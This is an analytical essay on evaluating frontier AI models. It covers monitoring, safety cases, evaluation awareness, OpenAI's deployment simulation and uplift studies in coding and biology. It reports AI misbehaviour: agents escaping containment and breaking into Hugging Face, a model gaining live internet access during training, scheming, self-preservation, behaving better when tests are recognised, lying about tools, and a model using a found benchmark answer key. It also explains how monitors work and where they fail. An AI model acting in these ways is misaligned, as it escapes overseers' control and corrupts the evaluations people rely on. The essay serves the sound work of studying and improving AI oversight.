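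Reports differ on how certain OpenAI was. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had determined that Astra posed a critical risk, while OpenAI itself wrote of preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. This difference matters because the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with critical cyber capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI allowed some Astra training and evaluation to continue under its strictest controls. A rule that takes effect only when a capability is certain can leave a company free to continue development while the capability is in doubt.

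On 20 September, a model in training gained access to the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI later decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. It also held back the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

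These cases come from one company that chose to disclose them, so we can't use them to estimate how often hazards appear before release. They do show that a model can cause serious harm, or require emergency measures, before any release-time evaluation is due.

### Continuous monitoring and its false alarms

In OpenAI's expanded monitoring system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts OpenAI's staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

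OpenAI tested the system by replaying the records of the July incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. If staff had then taken 30 minutes to decide, a pause would have come more than 29 hours before the break-in. But OpenAI expanded the system after learning what had happened, so the replay is a weak test. The September alert is better evidence because the system detected a new incident while it was under way. Neither case measures how many incidents the system misses. An attack that took only 20 minutes could also be over before anyone intervened.

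OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, though this varies considerably between workloads. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security requirements also caused significant costs and delays to research.

False alarms are harder to plan for. Suppose a company monitors 10,000 runs a day, and on average one run in 100,000 is dangerous. Its monitor catches 95% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. The staff would get about ten false alarms a day and one real alarm every ten or eleven days, so they might well dismiss the real one.

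A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms, but it would also miss more dangerous runs. Adding a second check is often better. If automated investigators reject 90% of the false alarms and pass on 95% of the real ones, the staff will see one false alarm a day and still get a real alarm about every eleven days. OpenAI's multistage design offers this advantage, provided that the later stages don't share the blind spots of the earlier ones.

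Testing capabilities more often also produces more false alarms. If a safe model has a 5% chance of failing each test, and the tests are independent, its chance of failing at least once in a year is 19% with quarterly tests, 46% with monthly tests and 93% with weekly ones. If the developer acts only when a retest also fails, the yearly chance of a false alarm with monthly tests falls to 3%. But if each test detects a real problem 80% of the time, requiring two failures reduces the detection rate to 64%. A developer could take minor precautions after the first failure and reserve disruptive ones, such as stopping a training run, for a confirmed result.

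Capability tests would be necessary even with a perfect monitor. A monitor observes what a model does with its current tasks and tools, while a test can reveal what the model could do with others. If nobody has asked a model to attack a network, a monitor may have nothing to detect, even if the model would succeed on its first attempt.

Stronger containment reduces the harm when a monitor fails, but it makes research harder. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who explained that thousands of researchers build and modify training environments, which need access to many tools and resources. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that separating data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this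 burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI nevertheless went ahead with offline training, and built a large indexed collection of stored web content for its models to use instead. Its decision shows that offline training is feasible, but does not yet show how much it slows research or how well it prepares models for the real internet.

### Outside evaluators and safety cases

If a developer decides for itself when to test and whether an alarm is serious, it has a commercial reason to choose the convenient answer. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work within the companies. These evaluators could raise objections before a training run begins or while a model is still in internal use.

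Under Anthropic's current policy, external reviewers receive a Risk Report within a week of its submission to the board, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. External review is required only if the report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. A trust that helps govern the company can also request a review.

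Embedded evaluators would have much earlier access, but it may be difficult to keep them independent. Anthropic excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its employees. Embedded evaluators will find such ties harder to avoid because they work alongside those employees every day. They also need the authority to see internal models without waiting for the company to decide that a review is due, or they will depend on the same triggers as other evaluators.

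Safety cases could move the decision earlier still. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, like those that aviation and nuclear power companies use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledged that the same rigour is difficult to achieve for AI. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. In November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced.

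The main advantage of a safety case is that it changes the burden of proof. Work doesn't begin until somebody has given good reasons to expect that it will be safe, whereas with periodic tests it usually continues until somebody finds a problem. This would help with hazards that arise in training, where a test at release comes too late.

Developers can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Before its largest run, OpenAI conducted smaller training runs and evaluations to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. A safety case based on such evidence assumes that the larger model will behave similarly, and a sudden gain in ability would undermine that assumption. Developers can reduce this risk by stating in advance how capable they expect the model to be at several checkpoints during the run, testing it at each one, and stopping if it exceeds their predictions. These tests delay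 training, and if they are rushed, they may underestimate the model's ability and lead the developer to continue when it should stop.

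## Behaviour under test and behaviour in use

A test of the right checkpoint at the right time still shows only how the model behaves in a test. The result has ecological validity to the extent that it also holds in real use. Suppose a hospital's medical chatbot gives harmful advice in 1 of 1,000 test conversations but in 1 of 200 real ones. The difference could arise because patients ask about things the test left out, or describe their symptoms less clearly than the testers did. The hospital's app may add instructions, memory or a search tool that the test lacked. The model may also have detected that it was being tested and responded more carefully.

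Each of these causes needs its own remedy. More representative prompts would correct for different inputs, but not for a different technical environment or for evaluation awareness. Such prompts are also hard to get. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) notes that the best data comes directly from a system's intended users, and that evaluators can rarely collect this data before release.

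The technical environment can matter as much as the model's version. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the public website and the API, the direct connection for programmers that most benchmarks use. They submitted each prompt to both within seconds, repeated it five times, and switched off personalisation. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. For a model that scores 95% through the API, a 3.4-point drop increases errors by about two-thirds, from 5% to 8.4%.

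Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the website's behaviour through the API by adding leaked system prompts and changing the randomness and reasoning settings, but this did not reliably close the gap. They can't say what causes it, because the companies don't reveal which checkpoint the website uses, and part of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models. Whatever the cause, an outside evaluator with only the API can't correct for the difference.

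### Recognising a test and mentioning it

"Evaluation awareness", a term that does not imply consciousness, can mean that a model identifies a test when asked, mentions unprompted that it seems to be in one, or behaves differently because of it. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, credit the term "evaluation awareness" to Needham and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that leading models can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts that resemble ordinary use. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model that correctly identifies a test when asked may not have considered whether it was being tested while it was doing the task.

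Evaluators can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this misses any awareness the model doesn't put into words. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describes a method that translates a model's internal activity into text. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, these translations showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified and under 1% for real conversations. These percentages are rough because the translations may sometimes be wrong or reflect the exam-like content of a problem.

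Heidari and colleagues compared internal signals of testing with explicit remarks about it in six open-weight models. They built a probe, a simple formula that reads a model's internal activity, from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in wording about tests and real users. At each model's best layer, the probe distinguished a random benchmark prompt from a random real one more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers on an honesty benchmark contained no remark suggesting it might be a test. Prompts with a strong internal signal were hardly more likely than others to produce such a remark, with a correlation below 0.19. Evaluators therefore can't conclude from a lack of such remarks that a model mistook the test for real use.

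### Does recognition change behaviour?

Comparing models doesn't show whether awareness of being tested changes their behaviour. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 showed awareness of being tested in 42.6% of cases and had a self-preservation rate of only 12.7%. It may have behaved well because it recognised the test, or it may simply have little tendency to protect itself. Researchers can separate these explanations only by changing a model's awareness and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

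OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied scheming in 2025. A model is scheming when it covertly pursues goals of its own. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about its situation, and decreased when they inserted reasoning about being in a test. Training against scheming also reduced covert behaviour, but it made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from better recognition of tests.

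Later experiments mostly used steering, which strengthens or weakens a particular signal in a model's internal activity. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic weakened signals for fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model mentioned testing less often and misbehaved more. The effect was smaller for Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that steering led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly in cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic offers two interpretations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests, or wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also wonder this about real requests.

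*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering changed compliance with harmful requests by different amounts and in different directions depending on the model. In the self-preservation study, strengthening awareness in Nemotron 49B cut the self-preservation rate from 56.7% to 39.9%, while suppressing it had almost no effect. The unsteered model had used words suggesting awareness in only 0.8% of its answers, so there was probably little to suppress. Its original score may be about right, but a more suspicious version of the same model would look safer than it is. Knecht and colleagues are more sceptical in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (2026).

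The purpose a model attributes to a test also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its abilities than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. Suppressing both kinds of reasoning could therefore raise or lower measured compliance, depending on which is more common.

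A model's awareness that it is being tested can also raise its capability score. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that a question came from BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it.

The experiments show that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, often for the better, but they provide no general correction factor. The size of the correction can decide whether a model passes. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the acceptable limit is 10%. If recognising tests lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%. Estimating that reduction by steering requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues for giving them this access. Heidari and colleagues cite one outside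 evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often.

### Replaying real conversations

An alternative is to make the test so similar to ordinary use that there is little to recognise. OpenAI's deployment simulation, published in June 2026, does this with real conversations:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
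2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each known kind and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as hate speech, and most of the others concerned misalignment, such as lying about the results of a web search. GPT-5 served only as a starting point, so the study contains forecasts for the other three releases. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively and fixed only those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

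The method did well at avoiding recognition. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test. They also searched its reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about oversight:

| Source of transcripts | Called a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test unprompted | Reasoned about oversight |
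|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME mathematics | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Every group of traditional tests scored between 98.9% and 100% in the first column, largely because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. The 26.8% comes almost entirely from one of the 15 scheming tests, which was about sabotaging a safety evaluation. In eight of the 15, GPT-5.2 never mentioned a test, although it identified nearly every transcript as a test when asked.

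Open mentions were rarer in the simulation than in real use. In a forum discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues, one participant suggested that failing tools make models suspicious, and that the simulation had fewer such failures. The comparison also used GPT-5.2 to replay its own conversations. In an actual forecast, the new model continues a conversation that another model began, and it might notice the difference.

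### Predicting which way a rate will move

A developer may first want to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult conversations, predicted this for the nine kinds of disallowed content that both covered. Over three releases, there were 27 changes to predict. The simulation predicted the direction of 20 correctly, and Challenging Prompts 16. For the 13 changes in which the real rate shifted by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right about 12 and Challenging Prompts about 7.

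Three of the simulation's five additional successes on large changes concerned extremism. Every model scored 0% on the difficult prompts for extremism, so those prompts predicted no change and counted as wrong each time. These failures count fairly against the difficult prompts, since a test that always returns zero can't detect a change, but they also mean that the simulation's lead depends heavily on one category. Without extremism, the simulation is right on 9 of ten large changes and the difficult prompts are right on 7.

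The simulation also made some impressive forecasts of exact rates. These are five of the 20 for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
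| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, and the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Both figures are less impressive when compared with simply assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Based on the published rates for GPT-5.4, this assumption was also wrong by a median factor of about 1.5, and the old rates had a correlation of 0.87 with the new ones, compared with 0.88 for the simulation. Correlations this high are easy to get because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others.

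### No better overall than last time's rates

Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would outperform the old rates. They scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the number of cases they later counted. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 misbehaviours but slightly worse on average, and the result did not support their prediction (p = 0.66).

The simulation adds errors to every forecast, which matters most when the true rate barely changes. Its forecast was closer to the true rate than the old rate was for eight of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine more stable ones. A developer doesn't know before release which group a misbehaviour belongs to. Eight forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and only five of them correctly predicted whether the rate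 would rise or fall. The study's own test of direction is more favourable because it compares simulated rates for both models, so constant errors in the simulation cancel out.

The simulation's worst prediction was for calculator hacking, the fake web searches first seen in GPT-5.1. It predicted that the rate would fall to about a sixth of its previous level, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method. Without this case, the simulation's average score would have been close to that of the old rates, but still no better.

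The researchers also changed the analysis twice. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. By then the model was in use, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes. They had calculated the estimates from the difficult prompts incorrectly, and they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. These are the p-values for the simulation's advantage at each stage:

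| Version | Against the old rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Both corrections made OpenAI's method look worse, which is evidence that the researchers were honest. The researchers also warn that the final 0.047 is not a confirmatory result. The forecasts they registered before release did not significantly outperform either alternative.

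These results apply only to the filtered ChatGPT traffic that the study sampled. The sample excluded API traffic and attached files, so a company that uses the model to process its own documents through the API may see quite different rates.

### Where the errors come from

A forecast can go wrong because users' conversations changed or because the simulation differed technically from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, using conversations from its own users. If the forecast from old conversations is 10 cases per 100,000, the simulation with new conversations gives 20, and the real rate is 60, then the change in conversations accounts for a factor of two and the technical differences for a factor of three.

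For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect reproduction of the product, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was software that produced replies differently from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed it. If they are right, the next set of forecasts should be noticeably better. But errors from the two sources can cancel, so fixing one could make some forecasts worse.

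Even a perfect simulation would have to predict rates that change over time. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, so the variation isn't due to users alone. GPT-5.4's real rates come from two weeks in March, and the same forecasts could have been more or less accurate in other weeks. Williams and colleagues now think it may be better to sample only the most recent conversations, instead of sampling from a long period as they did.

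### Simulating an agent's tools

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they read files, run programs and contact other computers, often hundreds of times in one job. The files may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model write what each tool would have returned. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 jobs that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. The second model had access to the original job, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past tool results and read-only network services. A third model then saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model worked without these resources and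 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This is good evidence of realism, with some limits. The researchers used only jobs for which they had the full code, and they tuned the simulator over several rounds against the same kind of judge. Continuations that look real could still contain the wrong amount of misbehaviour. In a direct check, simulating GPT-5.4 on its own jobs produced rates similar to its real ones. That supports the simulated environment, but it doesn't test a forecast for a new model, and the paper's rates for GPT-5.5 are only predictions.

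### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside evaluators can't replay private ChatGPT conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

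The forecasts based on WildChat were surprisingly good given how old and simple its conversations are. In the main study, they were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for a rough comparison, but too unreliable to settle whether to release a model.

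Some forecasts were much less accurate than the averages suggest. Sheahan and Carroll report that, for a slightly larger set of models, 95% of the predictions based on WildChat fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate (1.04 orders of magnitude). Errors were about 37 times larger for the six misbehaviours most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. Few of these old conversations involve tools, so an outside evaluator's forecasts would be least reliable for agentic use, the fastest-growing kind.

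Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know what the model believed.

### Old conversations, private data and self-grading

The most basic objection to deployment simulation is that old conversations can't show what people will do with new abilities. If a new model can manage a bank account for the first time, nobody will have asked the old one to do it. Williams and colleagues accept this and warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden expansion in what a model can do. The modest input errors for GPT-5.4 are reassuring only about similar releases, where the new model does roughly the same things as the old one in the same product.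 Evaluators still need to write tests for new abilities, even if models recognise them as tests.

The simulation also stops after one reply. A user who gets a false answer may act on it, argue or ask for more, and the model's next reply could be worse. In preliminary experiments, simulating several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts. However, the graders looked for misbehaviour in single replies, so these experiments don't rule out harms that develop over a long conversation.

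A developer that runs the simulation also chooses the traffic, defines the misbehaviours and supplies the grader. Preregistration limits the developer's freedom to choose favourable results afterwards, and OpenAI published several unfavourable ones. But comparing forecasts with outcomes can't expose a bad grader, because the same grader produces both numbers. If it misses half of all fabricated facts, a true rate of 200 per 100,000 will appear as 100 both in the forecast and after release, so the forecast will look perfect.

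Sheahan and Carroll faced a similar problem when they used an OpenAI model to judge 15 models from four companies, and they warned that it might be "marking its own homework". Using a different OpenAI model as the judge barely changed the ranking, but two models from one company may share preferences. The ranking's close agreement with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for alignment testing, on the 11 models that both covered is better evidence against favouritism because Petri comes from another company.

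Outsiders could check the grader without seeing all the traffic. A trusted evaluator could read a random sample of replies inside the company, including many that the grader had passed, and publish how often the grader was wrong. The embedded evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit would be well placed to do this. They could also register the forecasts themselves, so that the company that wants to release the model would not decide what to predict or when to revise a prediction.

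## From proxy measures to real-world exposure

Deployment simulation forecasts how often a model will misbehave, but not how much harm will result. If a chatbot helps with violent wrongdoing in 16 of every 100,000 replies, the harm depends on who receives those replies, what they try to do with them, and whether they succeed. The rate is a proxy, measured in place of the harm itself, and test scores are usually less direct proxies.

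### Five links from a score to harm

Suppose a model can break into simulated office networks, and an evaluator wants to know how many serious break-ins will follow its release. All the values here are invented:

| Link | Question | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How often does the model succeed in the test? | 60% of simulated networks |
| Access | How many people can get this help, despite its price and the model's safeguards? | 2 million |
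| Attempted use | How many of them try, and how often? | 1 in 10,000 each year, on five networks each |
| Success outside the test | How much less often do real attacks succeed? | Unknown |
| Consequences after safeguards | How many successful attacks do serious damage despite later defences? | Half |

Access and attempted use together give 1,000 attacks a year. If real networks are as easy to break into as simulated ones, 600 attacks will succeed and 300 will do serious damage. If alert staff and better defences cut the success rate to a hundredth of the test result, six will succeed and three will do serious damage. The evaluator can't tell from the test which estimate is closer. Running the test 1,000 independent times would measure the test's 60% success rate to within about 3 percentage points, but this would only narrow the higher estimate to between 285 and 315 seriously damaging attacks.

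Several links are usually uncertain. If four of them could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 10,000. Independent errors partly cancel, though. Their variances add on a logarithmic scale, so the typical range is √4 = 2 powers of ten, or a factor of 100 either way. The range is wider if the errors have a common cause, such as an evaluator who overestimates both how many attackers there are and how skilled they are.

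The model is also responsible only for the harm it adds. If two of the three serious break-ins would have happened without the model, it added one. Researchers call the improvement over what people could do without the model "uplift", and measuring it requires a comparison group.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Real-world success is easiest to study in programming, where experienced people routinely decide whether code is good enough to use. In March 2026, METR published a study of whether project maintainers would accept code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and that passed the benchmark's tests.

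Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, which covered 95 of its 500 issues. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change. They decided whether to merge each change (add it to the project) or request improvements, and gave their main reason for any rejection.

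Maintainers don't always agree about what counts as good code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply an average benchmark score of about 58%, a raw acceptance rate of about 23% and an adjusted rate of about 33%.

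The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline. With only 47 human-written changes, the 95% Wilson interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%. Using those endpoints in place of 68% would make the gap about 16 or 29 points. The gap is therefore real, but its size is less certain than the standard error suggests.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the automatic tests. This could underrate the models, since OpenAI's audit found that some SWE-bench tests reject correct code. But when maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 issues, they found only one issue where the tests had rejected a correct fix.

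The maintainers' objections ranged from poor style to code that broke other features or didn't fix the problem. The gap was similar when METR counted a change as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, so fussiness about details alone doesn't explain it.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. Among models that set a record when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rates rose faster than benchmark scores.

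METR warns that these results do not show a fundamental limit on capability. Each model had one attempt and couldn't respond to the review, while human developers usually revise after feedback. Better prompts might also have prevented many of the style complaints. The study is therefore good evidence of what happens when a company treats an agent's first version as finished, but much weaker evidence of what the agent could achieve with a reviewer's help.

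The choice of grader matters even more on METR's time-horizon scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the automatic tests and about eight minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both figures are imprecise because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length.

### Much more code, a few more releases

Accepted code still has to become software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub who adopted AI coding tools. It compared each one with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

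The study covers autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. With all three, commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects that developers worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%. But the study sets the effect of the agents that work alone on releases to zero, because they can't release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 140% and releases by 30%, which is still a large difference.

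Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at Docker, a programming tool without AI. Developers who adopted Docker settled at about 23% more commits than before, compared with 109% more for those who adopted agents that work alongside the developer. Busy periods could therefore account for part of the increase, but not most of it.

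Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains at later stages to human bottlenecks. People still have to review code, combine it and decide when to release it. In their model of this process, if output at one stage grows by a factor A while human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by:

gain = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The values 0.75 and 0.25 come from fitting the model to the results for autocomplete. The exponents come from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human work at the next stage. Applying the formula repeatedly, starting from the measured increase in lines of code, gives these results:

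| Stage | Measured increase | Calculated increase |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | Starting value |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

The researchers fitted the model to these same figures, so the close match isn't independent evidence for it. According to the formula, the bottleneck is so strong that even an unlimited supply of code would increase output at the next stage by only 59%. Agents that work alongside developers did considerably better than the model predicted, probably because they also help with later stages.

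A dangerous project with several stages might have similar bottlenecks. The calculation for the office networks assumed that doubling the model's success rate would double the harm, which would be too pessimistic if attackers' own skills were the main limit. Harm could also rise suddenly once a model could complete the stage that had been holding attackers back.

Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen on three of the four marketplaces studied and changed little on the fourth. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase on any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data also exclude software that companies build for internal use, where the benefits may be larger.

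### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

In biology, the results of knowledge tests are much more alarming than those of the one large laboratory trial. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 difficult questions about problems in virus experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on parts of it, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% without human help.

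*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use this knowledge. On eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them. The study was small. Ten people did the written tests, and 47 others usually did one coding task each.

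Almost 90% of the study's participants also reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information from the models despite their safeguards.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AI assistance in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers, which are filters that detect dangerous requests. No participant received a protocol or technical help from staff.

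The tasks represented steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. If AI had raised the success rate from the observed 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of producing a significant result. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with effects ranging from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to more than doubling it.

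To get more information from the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks, which also included measuring liquids accurately and measuring RNA. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Their model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This is suggestive, but they designed the analysis after seeing the results, and the interval includes both a moderate reduction in success and an increase large enough to worry a biosecurity official.

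Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. More of them completed the cell culture task (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). AI may therefore help people get further without helping many of them reach the end within eight weeks.

The trial's upper limit of 2.62 is just below the lower limit of 2.63 in the computer-based study, although both used models of about the same generation. This suggests the benefit is smaller in the laboratory, but the two ratios aren't directly comparable. More than half of the control group completed the cell culture task, so even if everyone with AI had succeeded, the ratio for that task would have been only 1.8.

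Hong and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks miss important parts of laboratory work. Experts write the questions in precise technical language, whereas novices may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Much of the work also depends on skills that are easier to learn by watching someone. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Better training in using AI might help, but participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture.

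### What the trial says about newer models

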